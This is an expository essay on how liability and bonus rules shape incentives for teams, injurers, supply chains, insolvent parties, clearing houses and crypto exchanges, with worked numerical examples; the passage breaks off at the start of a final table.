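Suppose two agents can each work, at a cost of 4, to prevent a failure. They succeed with a probability of 20 per cent if neither works, 40 per cent if one does and 80 per cent if both do. Each agent gets a bonus of 10 for success. If the other agent works, working raises the probability by 40 points and the expected bonus by 4, which is just enough to cover the cost. If the other does not, working adds only 20 points and raises the expected bonus by only 2. So there are two equilibria, one in which both agents work and one in which neither does.

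A bonus of slightly more than 20 makes the first agent work whatever the second does. The second can rely on this, so slightly more than 10 is enough for it. The total is about 30, whereas equal bonuses would have to total about 40 to rule out the bad equilibrium. The agents have the same costs and abilities, but one gets about twice as much as the other because their efforts are complementary. If an agent added less when the other worked, a bonus that kept both working would also be enough to make one agent work alone.

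### What a principal can achieve with bonuses alone

Bonuses are often the only instrument available, because the agents have no money to pay fines. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Contracts*, study a principal who hires a team for a project that either succeeds or fails, and who sees only the result. The payments cannot be negative. Let *f*(*S*) be the probability of success if the agents in team *S* work, and *c*ᵢ the cost of working as a fraction of what success is worth. The smallest share of that value that makes agent *i* work when the others do is

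αᵢ = *c*ᵢ / [*f*(*S*) − *f*(*S* without *i*)].

An agent that makes little difference therefore needs a large share. The principal keeps (1 − Σαᵢ) · *f*(*S*).

Suppose three inspectors look for a fault that will cost a building's owner 90 if nobody finds it. Inspecting carefully costs each of them 4 and raises the probability of finding the fault by 10 percentage points, so it is worth 9 on average, as care was in the original example. For careful inspection to be worthwhile, each inspector needs a bonus of 40 when the fault is found, which is 4/9 of what the owner saves.

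| Inspectors hired | Expected saving | Expected bonuses | Owner keeps | Total benefit after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 18 | 16 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 27 | 36 | −9 | 15 |

The cooperative outcome is to hire all three, but a profit-seeking owner hires one. If the owner could fine inspectors, it could pay each 32 when they find the fault and collect 8 from each when they do not. Each inspector's payoff would still differ by 40 between the two outcomes, but with three inspectors the average payment to each would be 0.3 × 32 − 0.7 × 8 = 4, which just covers the cost of inspection. The owner would then hire all three and keep the full 15.

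A public body might aim for the greatest total benefit instead of profit. If the bonuses must come out of the savings, the shares can total at most 1, and the body does best by hiring two inspectors, for a benefit of 10. That is twice what the profit-seeking owner keeps. Aharoni, Hoefer and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts*, prove that this ratio is at most 5, however many agents there are, if no agent adds more to a larger team than to a smaller one within it.

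The reason is clearest for a team of many small contributors whose shares total 1, which leaves the principal nothing. The principal can split this team into two groups with equal total shares. One group produces at least half of the original value by itself, and its members now need smaller shares because each adds more to a smaller team. The principal can hire only that group and keep at least half of what it produces, which is at least a quarter of the original value. If agents instead add more to larger teams, the ratio has no upper limit.

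Finding the best team can also take too much computation, because *n* agents can form 2ⁿ teams. Even if their contributions add up, the exact problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no fast algorithm to solve every case. A fast algorithm can still come as close to the optimum as required. If agents add less to larger teams, an algorithm by Dütting and colleagues guarantees a fixed fraction of the best profit and needs the success probabilities of only a manageable number of teams.

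No algorithm can get arbitrarily close in that case without asking exponentially many such questions. The proof hides a group of good agents, a fifth of the total, among the rest. Large teams give no information about who is good, and small teams chosen without knowing who is good almost never contain enough good agents to be informative.

Aharoni and colleagues prove that the principal can get at least 1/468 of the greatest feasible total benefit in this setting, using only questions about the value of particular teams. The guarantee rises to 1/188 with a more powerful type of question, which asks for the best team when each agent has a given price. These are worst-case figures, and much better results are possible when agents are interchangeable and only the size of the team matters. If each additional agent also adds no more than the one before, a binary search over team sizes finds the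 team with the greatest total benefit.

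## Who should bear the loss when one failure causes others?

Chains of failures need a different rule from accidents between two people. When a car hits a pedestrian, a court can look into how the driver and the pedestrian each behaved. It therefore knows much more than a regulator who can only measure the pollution in a river, and it can give both people a full incentive to take care. Brown worked this out in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973). *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* calls his model the first formal economic model of torts, the wrongs for which courts award damages.

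### How liability rules affect care

Suppose taking care costs the driver and the pedestrian 4 each, and each one's care lowers the expected loss by 7. The expected loss is 24 if neither takes care, 17 if one does and 10 if both do. In the cooperative outcome, both take care, and the total cost is 8 + 10 = 18. The pedestrian is the one injured and bears whatever part of the loss the driver does not have to pay.

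| Rule | When the driver pays | Who takes care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Never | Pedestrian | 21 |
| Strict liability | Always | Driver | 21 |
| Equal split | Always, but only half | Nobody | 24 |
| Negligence | If the driver was careless | Both | 18 |
| Strict liability with contributory negligence | Unless the pedestrian was careless | Both | 18 |
| Comparative negligence | In full if only the driver was careless, in part if both were | Both | 18 |

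Under plain strict liability, the pedestrian gets full compensation, so has no reason to take care. Under negligence, a driver who expects the pedestrian to be careful takes care, because the driver would pay 4 for care but an expected 17 in damages without it. The pedestrian then bears any remaining loss and also takes care, because care plus the expected loss comes to 4 + 10 = 14, compared with 17 without care. As Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents*, Brown showed that all three rules in the lower half of the table lead to the right care if the court sets its standards correctly. This result doesn't depend on how comparative negligence divides a loss between two careless people, because neither expects the other to be careless.

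A court that can see who was careless needs to raise only that person's payment, unlike under a balanced rule based on the total loss. If only the driver is careless, the driver bears the loss of 17, and if only the pedestrian is careless, the pedestrian does. Each risks bearing the whole loss, though only one of them can ever have to. This also works with several injurers, because anyone who is careless while the others are careful bears the whole loss.

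A negligence standard requires the court to observe how much care people took and work out how much they should have taken, whereas plain strict liability only requires it to measure the harm. A negligence standard also leaves out precautions that a court cannot check, such as how often a driver looks in the mirror. People will also comply with a standard that is too strict. If the court demanded a further precaution that cost the driver 5 and prevented a loss of only 2, the driver would still take it, because breaching the standard would also mean paying for the remaining loss of 10.

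These results assume that people know in advance whether they will be the injurer or the victim, but two drivers who might collide don't know this. Kim and Feldman (2003), in *Victim or Injurer*, find that only two negligence-based rules, pure comparative negligence and equal division, guarantee efficiency when people don't know their roles in advance.

### How much risky activity each rule allows

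Suppose the figures above apply to a single car trip, which is worth 9 to the driver. Under negligence, a careful driver pays only 4 for care and makes the trip. But the trip also leaves an expected loss of 10, so it costs 14 in total, more than it is worth. Under strict liability, the driver would bear the full 14 and stay at home.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) introduced this distinction between how much care people take and how much they engage in an activity. Strict liability with contributory negligence gives drivers the right incentive to limit their driving, but careful pedestrians are compensated for every accident and so walk too much. Under negligence, pedestrians walk the right amount, given how much others drive, but drivers drive too much. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm alone can get both activity levels right. For that, each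 side would have to bear the whole loss, and a court that does not judge how much people drive or walk cannot single out the one who did too much. Balanced rules for teams fail for the same reason.

Payments to an outsider could again solve the problem. If drivers paid the state for the harm and pedestrians received nothing, both would choose the right levels of care and activity. But Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) object in *Sharing Residual Liability* that victims who get no compensation have no reason to sue, so courts might never hear about the accidents.

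In practice, the choice depends on whose activity it is more important to limit. Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as using explosives. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) rejects the requirement that the activity be uncommon. Whether the activity is common doesn't matter in the example either, since a trip that leaves an expected loss of 10 does so however many other people make similar trips.

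If the victims are the injurer's customers, prices can help limit how much of the risky activity takes place. Under negligence, restaurants that take due care don't pay for food poisoning, so customers bear the remaining risk. Those who know the risk will weigh it along with the price when deciding how often to eat out, but those who underestimate it will eat out too often. Under strict liability, restaurants include the expected damages in their prices, so customers' beliefs about the risk no longer matter.

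### Splitting losses when nobody was negligent

In the example, an expected loss of 10 remains even when both people are careful. The usual rules make one person bear all of this residual loss, either the victim (under negligence) or the injurer (under strict liability). In the seventeenth century, Hugo Grotius proposed dividing it between them, but economists long objected that sharing losses weakens the incentive to take care.

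Carbonara and colleagues show that this objection does not apply if people share only the losses that occur when nobody was negligent. Suppose the driver and the pedestrian split a loss equally if both were careful, but if only one was careless, that person bears all of it. Each then loses 4 + 5 = 9 with care and 17 without. The equal split in the table fails because it also covers losses caused by carelessness.

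Sharing can also balance how much each side does. Suppose *z* trips are worth 12*z* − *z*²/2 to the driver after the cost of care, *z* walks are worth the same to the pedestrian, and each trip or walk adds 4 to the expected loss. The efficient number is 8 of each. A driver who bears a share σ of the residual loss makes 12 − 4σ trips, and the pedestrian takes 12 − 4(1 − σ) walks. If one side bears the whole residual loss, the other chooses 12 instead of 8, which wastes 8. If they split it equally, both choose 10, and the waste is 2 + 2 = 4.

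The best division depends on the activities. If each trip added 8 to the loss instead of 4, the driver should bear 80 per cent. Carbonara and colleagues also recommend a smaller share for the side whose activity is more valuable. If people dislike risk, sharing the loss also insures them against accidents without weakening their incentive to take care.

Putting the whole loss on one group may be better than sharing it when two activities are especially dangerous in combination, like cycling and walking on the same trail, because that group would then largely stay away. Shavell's model partly fits this case, since accidents in it increase with the product of miles driven and miles walked.

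Courts can rarely measure all these factors, and Carbonara and colleagues see sharing the loss as a practical response. But an equal split can waste more than strict liability does. If trips add 8 and walks add 4, an equal split wastes 10, strict liability wastes 8, and the best division wastes 6.40.

### When the court does not know what care would have cost

A court may not know who could have prevented an accident. In *The Filtering Effect of Sharing Rules*, Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2004) consider a harm of 100 that only the injurer or only the victim could have prevented, with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent. Prevention would have cost that person either 30 or 70, with equal probability.

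If the injurer always pays, 40 per cent of the accidents still happen. Preventing one would have saved 100 minus an average cost of 50, so the expected waste is 0.4 × 50 = 20. If the injurer bears 60 and the victim 40, whoever can prevent the accident does so if prevention costs 30 but not if it costs 70. Half of the accidents then happen, but preventing each would have saved only 100 − 70 = 30, so the expected waste is 0.5 × 30 = 15. Sharing the loss therefore leads to more accidents but a lower total cost. If prevention costs are distributed symmetrically, each person's best share is the probability that they were the one who could have prevented the harm.

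If either person could have prevented the accident, sharing the loss also tempts each to leave prevention to the other. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that, when both people's prevention costs are spread evenly between zero and the same maximum, splitting the loss equally is better than charging it all to one person, but only if that maximum is more than about 1.37 times the harm.

In other cases, a court can see what everyone did but not what better precautions would have cost them. From 1941 to 1971, about 200 companies sold the drug DES, which doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. It later turned out to cause cancer in daughters of women who had taken it. Feess and Hege (2001), in *Safety Regulation and Monitor Liability*, point out that the harm would have been prevented if even one company had discovered the risk. A court could examine the companies' records, but to set a negligence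 standard it would need to know what effective tests would have cost each company.

Their rule avoids this problem. Suppose two monitors check independently for a fault, which causes harm *x* only if both miss it. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities of missing it, given the effort that each monitor's records show. Let *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂ be the average probabilities that the court would expect from efficient monitors, whose exact costs it does not know. If harm occurs, monitor 1 pays

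(*x*/2) · (1 + *p̄*₂/*p*₂ − *p̄*₁/*p*₁),

and monitor 2 pays the rest. Suppose the harm is 100 and the court expects each monitor to miss the fault 20 per cent of the time. If both do as expected, each pays 50. If monitor 1 cuts its effort and misses the fault 40 per cent of the time, it pays 75.

Harm also becomes more likely, so monitor 1's expected payment rises from 0.2 × 0.2 × 50 = 2 to 0.4 × 0.2 × 75 = 6. This increase of 4 equals the increase in expected harm, whereas under an equal split monitor 1 would pay only 2 more. Monitor 1 therefore weighs its own costs, which it never has to report, against the full harm. With more than two monitors, the rule arranges them in a ring, and each makes a transfer to one neighbour and receives one from the other.

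The rule is balanced, but this does not contradict the impossibility result for truthful mechanisms, because efficient effort is not a dominant action here. It is the best choice on average only if the other monitor also behaves efficiently. The payments can also be extreme. If monitor 1 were careful enough to miss only 5 per cent of faults, and monitor 2 did exactly as expected, monitor 2 would have to pay 200 for a harm of 100, and 100 of that payment would go to monitor 1.

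### Dividing the losses in a chain

When several monitors look for the same fault, harm occurs only if all of them fail, but in a supply chain one failure is enough because it makes everyone further down the chain fail too. In the 2024 model by Gudmundsson and colleagues, nobody observes how much the others invest in reliability before any failure, and a balanced rule divides the losses according to who failed first.

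Take a supplier and a manufacturer. If the supplier fails, the manufacturer loses 10 and cannot deliver its product, which costs the customers 90. If the supplier succeeds, the manufacturer may still fail by itself, causing only the loss of 90. With efficient investment, it succeeds with a probability of 0.8. We can find the right liability in three steps:

1. If the supplier fails, the total loss is 100. If it succeeds, the expected loss is still 0.2 × 90 = 18, so its success saves 82.
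2. Suppose the supplier spends *x* and succeeds with probability *p*(*x*). Another unit of spending saves the chain 82*p*′(*x*), so efficient spending satisfies 82*p*′(*x*) = 1. A supplier that has to pay *D* if it fails spends until *D* *p*′(*x*) = 1, so *D* should be 82.
3. Balance leaves 18 for the manufacturer to pay. If the supplier succeeds and the manufacturer fails, the manufacturer pays the full 90.

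The manufacturer bears the 18 as an indirect liability because it might have failed even if the supplier had not. This liability doesn't affect the manufacturer's investment, because it arises only when the supplier has already failed and that investment can no longer help. The rule can therefore charge the supplier its marginal contribution to the loss and still have the shares add up to the total loss, unlike the marginal-contribution rules for common resources.

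Gudmundsson and colleagues prove that, for a chain of any length, a balanced rule leads to efficient investment if and only if the first agent to fail, *i*, pays

ℓᵢ + Σ (*p*ᵢ₊₁ × … × *p*ₖ) ℓₖ,

where the sum runs over all later agents *k*, ℓₖ is the loss directly caused by *k*'s failure, and the probabilities are those under efficient investment. Each later loss counts only to the extent that the chain would otherwise have avoided it. For the supplier, the formula gives 10 + 0.8 × 90 = 82. For the manufacturer, which has nobody after it, it gives 90.

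In a longer chain, we can calculate liabilities backwards from the last agent. Suppose three agents' failures directly cause losses of 10, 40 and 50, and the second and third agents would succeed with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. The third agent's direct liability is 50, the second's is 40 + 0.9 × 50 = 85, and the first's is 10 + 0.8 × 85 = 78.

| First to fail | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays | Agent 3 pays | Total loss |
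|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 78 | 17 | 5 | 100 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

If agent 1 fails, agents 2 and 3 could divide the remaining 22 differently without changing anyone's investment. Gudmundsson and colleagues favour 17 for agent 2 (20 per cent of its direct liability) and 5 for agent 3 (10 per cent of its direct liability). This is the only efficient division in which agent 3 pays the same whether agent 1 or agent 2 fails first.

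It also removes conflicts of interest between the agents. In the two-agent chain, the manufacturer pays 18 if the supplier fails and an average of 18 if the supplier succeeds. The manufacturer therefore has no reason to want the supplier to invest more or less than it should.

### Making the first to fail pay for everything

If the supplier had to pay the full 100, it would spend too much on reliability. Suppose a further precaution costs 0.90 and makes the supplier's success one percentage point more likely. The precaution would save the chain only 0.82 but the supplier 1.00, so the supplier would take it. The manufacturer would owe nothing if the supplier failed, so it would prefer the supplier to fail.

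The waste can be much greater in a long chain. Suppose ten agents form a chain, and a failure anywhere in it causes a single loss of 100 at the last link. Each agent is certain to fail unless it spends 95, which guarantees that it succeeds. Keeping the chain intact costs 950, so it would be far better to accept the loss.

But if the first agent to fail pays the whole loss, agent 1 prefers spending 95 to paying 100. Agent 2 can then expect agent 1 to succeed, so it faces the same choice and also spends 95. The same reasoning applies to every later agent, so the agents together spend 950 to avoid a loss of 100. Each agent considers the whole loss its own failure would trigger, but not what others will spend to prevent the same loss. Gudmundsson and colleagues use a smooth version of this example to prove that the total cost can exceed the minimum by any factor if the chain is long enough.

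Charging too little can be just as inefficient. If each agent paid only for the loss its own failure directly causes, the supplier in the two-agent chain would owe 10 instead of 82. It would reject a precaution that cost 0.50 and saved the chain 0.82, because its own expected payment would fall by only 0.10.

### What the rule requires

The model assumes that everyone knows the possible losses and how investment affects each agent's reliability. The designer has to calculate how reliable the manufacturer would be if it invested efficiently, but does not need to observe what it invested. If that reliability were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the supplier should pay only 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55, and charging it 82 would lead it to invest too much. The manufacturer also has a reason to exaggerate its reliability, because persuading the designer that it was 0.95 would reduce its indirect liability from 18 to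 4.50.

The designer must also be able to observe where the chain broke. The rule extends easily to a chain that branches like a tree. But if two firms both supply parts that a third firm needs, and all three fail because of an earlier disruption, it is unclear how to divide the indirect liability between them. The formula for the first agent to fail probably still applies.

Finally, the agents must be able to pay. The supplier owes 82, although its failure costs its own customer only 10. If it had only 40, it would invest as if failure cost 40. Takata's defective airbags led to one of the largest car recalls in history. After Takata filed for bankruptcy, the carmakers eventually had to help pay for the recalls.

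## Who pays when those responsible cannot?

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls agents judgment-proof if they cannot pay in full the damages they legally owe, as with the supplier that owes 82 but has only 40. Other people then have to bear the rest of the loss.

### How a cap on payments weakens care

Suppose an accident causes harm of 100, the injurer is strictly liable, and each unit of care costs 1.50. The table shows how much each unit of care reduces the expected payment for agents with different assets.

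| Unit of care | Risk of an accident | Assets of 100 | Assets of 50 | Assets of 25 | Assets of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% → 12% | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1.20 |
| Second | 12% → 8% | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Third | 8% → 6% | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Fourth | 6% → 5% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Units the agent takes | | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cost of care plus expected harm | | 10.50 | 11 | 13.50 | 20 |

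Three units of precaution are efficient, and an agent that can pay for the whole harm takes three. Halving its assets halves what each unit saves it, so it takes fewer.

Shavell (2005), in an article on asset and insurance requirements, explains that judgment-proof agents also engage in risky activities too often. The agent with 25 spends 1.50 on care and expects to pay 0.12 × 25 = 3, so it takes up any activity worth more than 4.50 to it, even though the activity costs 13.50 when the whole harm is counted.

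The cap weakens the incentive to take care even more when care makes accidents less severe instead of less frequent. An agent with 50 would save nothing by installing a sprinkler system that reduced the harm from a fire from 100 to 60, because it would lose all 50 either way.

A negligence rule is less sensitive to the cap. If the court requires three units of care, the third unit removes the agent's whole liability instead of only a small part. The agent with 50 complies because that costs it 4.50, while its best alternative, two units of care, costs 3 + 4 = 7. In this example, every agent with more than 25 complies.

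Regulators can also require assets of 100 from anyone who takes up the activity. That restores the incentive to take care, but it excludes the agent with 25 even if the activity is worth 50 to it. Compulsory insurance would let this agent take part, but an insured agent has even less reason to be careful unless the insurer can observe care and adjust the premium. Some firms also deliberately limit what they can lose by moving a dangerous activity into a subsidiary with few assets.

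### Making the others pay

If several agents cause a loss and one is insolvent, a court can leave the missing share with the victim or pass it on to the other agents. Under several-only liability, each agent owes only its own share, so the victim bears the insolvent agent's share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole amount from any of the agents, and an agent that pays more than its share must try to recover the excess from the others.

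*Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* uses two hunters to show when the second rule applies. If both shoot a person and either shot would have been fatal, each hunter is liable for the death. If one wounds the victim's arm and the other the leg, the harm is divisible, and each pays only for the wound he caused.

Suppose two firms dump waste at the same landfill, and each could prevent a loss of 9 by spending 6 on safer containers. If both are solvent and split any loss equally, neither buys the containers, because each would save only 4.50. If the second firm has no assets, the first still saves only 4.50 under several-only liability. Under joint and several liability, the second firm's insolvency leaves the first to bear the whole loss, which gives it the right incentive to buy the containers because spending 6 saves it 9.

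The same rule can keep a careful firm from using the landfill. Suppose the landfill is worth 12 to the first firm, which adds 5 to the expected loss even with proper care, while an insolvent firm adds 10. The first firm should use the landfill, since 12 is more than 5. It does so if it pays half of the expected loss, or 7.50, but not if it has to pay all 15. Kornhauser and Revesz (2000), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, conclude that which rule deters better depends on how solvent the defendants are.

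Joint and several liability also affects the choice of partners. Suppose a firm can hire a waste contractor that charges 10, has no assets and leaves an expected loss of 9, or one that charges 14 and prevents the loss. If the firm is liable for only a third of the loss, the cheap contractor costs it 10 + 3 = 13, so the firm hires that one. Under joint and several liability, the cheap contractor costs it 10 + 9 = 19, so the firm hires the safe one if it can tell the two apart.

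Legislators have disagreed about who should cover missing shares under Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. *Evaluating the Effects of Alternative Superfund Liability Rules* describes a compromise in a Clinton administration bill. Firms that accepted a neutral assessment of their share would not have paid for insolvent polluters, but would still have paid part of the cost attributable to unidentifiable polluters.

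### Dividing too little among many claims

If nobody else is liable, the victims have to divide whatever the insolvent agent has left. Economists call this a claims problem. For example, the agent might have 200 and owe three victims 100, 200 and 300.

| Rule | Claim of 100 | Claim of 200 | Claim of 300 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 | Everyone gets the same fraction of their claim |
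| Equal awards | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | Everyone gets the same amount, up to their claim |
| Equal losses | 0 | 50 | 150 | Everyone loses the same amount, up to their claim |
| Talmud | 50 | 75 | 75 | Equal awards up to half of each claim, then equal losses |

The Talmud rule extends an ancient ruling about two people who both claim a garment. If one claims all of it and the other claims half, the second concedes half to the first, and they split the contested half equally. In the example, the first two claimants receive 125 between them. The first claims only 100 and so concedes 25 to the second. They split the other 100 equally, so they receive 50 and 75. The Talmud rule divides every pair's combined award this way, and Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler proved in 1985 that no other rule always does. They also showed that the Talmud rule gives the nucleolus of a corresponding cooperative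 game.

Other sets of axioms single out the remaining rules:

- Equal awards is the only rule that treats equal claims equally, ignores any part of a claim that exceeds the sum available, and gives the same result if the money arrives in instalments. Reducing the claim of 300 to 200 leaves all three awards at 66.7.
- Equal losses is the only rule that treats equal claims equally and meets two further conditions. Paying each claimant at the start whatever would remain after everyone else's full claims must not change the result. Nor must it matter if the available sum shrinks and the rule then divides the smaller sum with the earlier awards as claims.
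- Proportional division is the only rule under which claimants never gain by splitting a claim or merging several.

Under equal awards, the largest claimant can gain by splitting its claim among three companies that each claim 100. Each of the five resulting claimants gets 40, so its total award rises from 66.7 to 120. The same split raises its award from 75 to 120 under the Talmud rule. Under equal losses, claimants can gain by merging. If the two smaller claimants combine their claims into one for 300, they get 100 together instead of 50.

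Under proportional division, claimants gain nothing by splitting or merging claims, because every unit of a claim receives the same amount. To see why no other rule achieves this, suppose that splitting and merging never change the total that the claimants involved receive. If everyone except one claimant merges, their total stays the same, so the remaining claimant's award does too. That award can therefore depend only on the claimant's own claim, the sum of all claims and the money available. If the claimant splits a claim of 300 into three claims of 100, the claimant's total must also stay the same, so a claim of 300 must receive three times as much as a claim of 100.

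### The order in which a clearing house collects

A clearing house charges losses to different parties in a fixed order. In the example below, a member defaults and leaves a loss of 100. The amounts are invented, but the order is typical.

| Layer | Pays | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| The defaulter's margin, which it deposited in advance | 60 | Members limit their own risks |
| The house's own capital | 10 | The house demands enough margin and monitors members |
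| A common fund that all members pay into | 20 | Members watch the house and one another |
| Further payments from surviving members | 10 | The same, but members may also try to leave before they have to pay |

The defaulter's margin and its contribution to the common fund usually both go towards the loss. Margin works like an asset requirement because it ensures that a member has something to lose.

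The house's capital gives it a reason to set margins carefully, but only for moderate losses. Suppose a house with 10 of capital at stake lowers the margin from 60 to 50 to attract business. If the loss is 65, the house pays 10 instead of 5. If the loss is 100, it pays 10 either way, and the members pay 40 instead of 30. A house with little capital at stake is in the same position as a judgment-proof injurer.

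The common fund, like an equal split in a large group, gives each member little reason to prevent losses. The incentive is stronger when a few large members bear most of the cost.

*Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) lists what a clearing house can do after it has used its funds and auctioned the defaulter's positions. It can call on members for more money, withhold part of the gains it owes to traders on the winning side, or cancel some of their contracts. The last two measures impose losses on traders who did not default and may not have taken much risk.

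### When the winning traders pay

Crypto exchanges rely on this last resort much more directly. Their main product is the perpetual future, a bet with no expiry date on the movement of a price. Suppose a trader deposits 1,000 dollars and bets 10,000 that a price will rise. If the price falls by 9 per cent, the exchange starts to close the position. But if the price is moving quickly, the exchange may not close it until the fall has reached 12 per cent, when the trader has lost 1,200 dollars. The deposit covers 1,000, and the exchange has to find the other 200 elsewhere.

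An insurance fund, built up from the exchange's fees, pays first. If the fund runs out, the exchange closes profitable positions on the other side of the market, a process called automatic deleveraging. The owners of those positions keep their deposits but lose some of their profits. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) explains that exchanges do this immediately and by formula because their customers are pseudonymous, trade around the clock and can withdraw quickly, so a delay could cause a run on the exchange.

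Deleveraging creates moral hazard for both traders and the exchange. Traders can gain without limit but lose only their deposits. Chitra (2026) adds in *Autodeleveraging* that the exchange earns fees from large, risky positions while profitable traders cover the worst losses.

Most exchanges rank profitable positions by profit and leverage (the size of a position relative to the money behind it) and close them in that order. A few divide the shortfall proportionally, taking the same fraction of each trader's profit. Suppose three traders have profits of 100, 60 and 40, and the shortfall is 50. If the trader with the largest profit is first in the queue, that trader pays all 50 and ends up with less than the second. Proportional division takes 25, 15 and 10, which keeps the traders in the same order. Chitra shows that, under mild smoothness conditions, proportional division is the only rule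 that preserves this order, gives nobody a reason to split accounts, and takes the same fractions when all amounts grow by the same factor.

On 10 October 2025, Hyperliquid, the largest decentralised exchange for these contracts, closed positions worth $2.1 billion in 12 minutes. Chitra attributes these closures to deleveraging in his abstract, but in his main text and a later paper with colleagues he counts them as liquidations, which are closures of positions whose collateral is running out. The bankrupt accounts left a shortfall of about $100 million. Deleveraging involved 34,983 trades and affected 19,337 wallets.

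Chitra estimates that profitable traders lost between 45.0 and 51.7 million dollars more than necessary. He replayed the day's trades with and without deleveraging to calculate how much profit it removed. He then subtracted the amount needed to cover the gap between the exchange's valuation of the losing positions and the prices at which it could close them. If he is right, the rule was not balanced, because the winners paid more than the loss.

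The range depends on how long after each wave of closures Chitra values the positions. He also assumes that prices would have been the same without deleveraging, which nobody can check from public data. An earlier version of the paper counted deposits as well as profits, and he revised the figures after public criticism. In a similar replay, Chitra and colleagues found that the best of their alternative algorithms would have taken only about 3 million dollars too much.

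### Solvency, revenue and fairness

Chitra also proves that an exchange cannot always avoid such conflicts by choosing a better formula. His trilemma concerns three aims:

- Solvency: the exchange covers almost all shortfalls, however large the market grows.
- Revenue: it keeps at least some fixed fraction of the fees it could earn.
- Fairness: the largest profit remaining after deleveraging does not become negligible relative to the shortfall that traders cover.

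Under his assumptions, a rule fixed in advance can achieve at most two of them in a large market. The most important assumption is that shortfalls exceed fees on average. Suppose each of *n* positions leaves an average shortfall of 3 and brings in 2 in fees, so the exchange has to cover 3*n*. The largest individual profit grows more slowly than *n*, so the most that winning traders can fairly contribute becomes negligible next to 3*n*.

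To maintain fairness and revenue, an exchange must therefore leave much of the shortfall uncovered. To maintain solvency and revenue, it must take so much from the winners that it violates fairness. To maintain solvency and fairness, it needs nearly 3*n* from fees, but fees amount to only 2*n*. In this example, even if the exchange gives up all its revenue, someone outside has to provide the remaining *n*.

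The fairness condition is much stricter than its name suggests. Suppose the winners' profits total 9*n* and the exchange takes a third of every profit to cover the shortfall. Every winner, including the most successful, keeps two thirds of its profit. This rule still fails the condition in a large enough market, because any one trader's profit becomes tiny relative to the total shortfall. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a solvent and profitable exchange that treats winners proportionally, but it shows that such an exchange has to take a substantial part of their profits.

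The exchange may lose future business by taking those profits. Chitra reports that by late November 2025 the total value of open positions on Hyperliquid was almost 50 per cent lower than before the episode, while some competitors had recovered. Some commentators blamed the deleveraging, but the figures alone do not show how much of the fall was due to it rather than to other causes.

### Rules that work in stages

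On 10 October, Hyperliquid used deleveraging repeatedly as prices moved. Schlegel and Mamageishvili therefore look for path-independent rules, which give the same result whether an exchange reaches its final target in one step or several. Deciding how much of each position stays open is a version of the claims problem, with traders' positions as the claims and the total that can stay open as the sum to divide.

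The Talmud rule is not path-independent. If 300 is available for the three victims above, it awards them 50, 100 and 150. If they instead receive 200 first and 100 later, and the rule divides the second payment according to what each is still owed, they receive 75, 112.50 and 112.50 in total. Proportional division, equal awards and equal losses are path-independent.

Schlegel and Mamageishvili prove that these three rules belong to a single family. The family contains every path-independent rule that treats identical accounts equally, changes smoothly with the data, and gives the remaining traders the same result if others leave with their allotted positions. Proportional division is again the only member under which traders cannot gain by either splitting or merging accounts.

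If the rule must also work the same way at every scale, the main part of this family has one parameter, θ. Let ℓ be an account's leverage. Afterwards it is

ℓ′ = φ⁻¹(λ φ(ℓ)), where φ(*x*) = (e^(θ*x*) − 1)/θ,

and the exchange chooses λ between 0 and 1 so that the remaining positions add up to the target. As θ approaches 0, the rule becomes proportional division. As θ falls towards minus infinity, it becomes water-filling, which reduces the most leveraged accounts to a common level and leaves the rest alone. The table shows three accounts with 1 of their own money each, whose positions must fall from 12 to 9 in total.

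| Position before | Proportional (θ = 0) | θ = −1 | Water-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 3.29 | 3.50 |
| 6 | 4.50 | 3.83 | 3.50 |

Water-filling leaves the exchange with the smallest possible uncovered loss at any later price, because highly leveraged accounts go bankrupt first. Proportional division gives all traders the same percentage cut, but they cannot reduce their cut by using less leverage. Lowering θ gradually shifts the division from equal cuts to low risk.

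Splitting a position never benefits a trader under a rule with θ at or below zero, because it also splits the money behind the position. If θ is negative, merging can benefit the trader. Under water-filling, a trader who owns the first and third accounts keeps 5.50 of the accounts' combined position of 8. If the trader merges them, every account has a leverage of 4 and loses a quarter of its position, so the trader keeps 6. But merging also exposes the safe account's money to losses on the risky position.

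Another weakness of ranking traders by profit, as Hyperliquid's rule does, is that traders can change their recorded profit without changing their risk. Recorded profit depends on a position's opening price, which a trader can reset by closing and reopening the position. Schlegel and Mamageishvili study consistent rules that treat identical accounts equally and give the same result when the target falls in stages. They prove that traders can never gain from such resets if and only if the rule ignores opening prices.

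They also replayed the first substantial batch of deleveraging in each of 18 Hyperliquid markets on 10 October, keeping the total reduction in each market unchanged. Hyperliquid reduced 12,378 positions in this sample and closed 12,333 of them completely. In the table, the Gini coefficient measures how unequal the percentage cuts are, where 0 means they are all the same. The last column shows how far uncovered losses exceed those under water-filling if each market reaches its highest price of the next 24 hours.

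| Rule | Gini coefficient | Remaining positions that breach margin limits within 24 hours | Additional uncovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperliquid's actual cuts | 0.834 | 1.18% | $1,099,300 |
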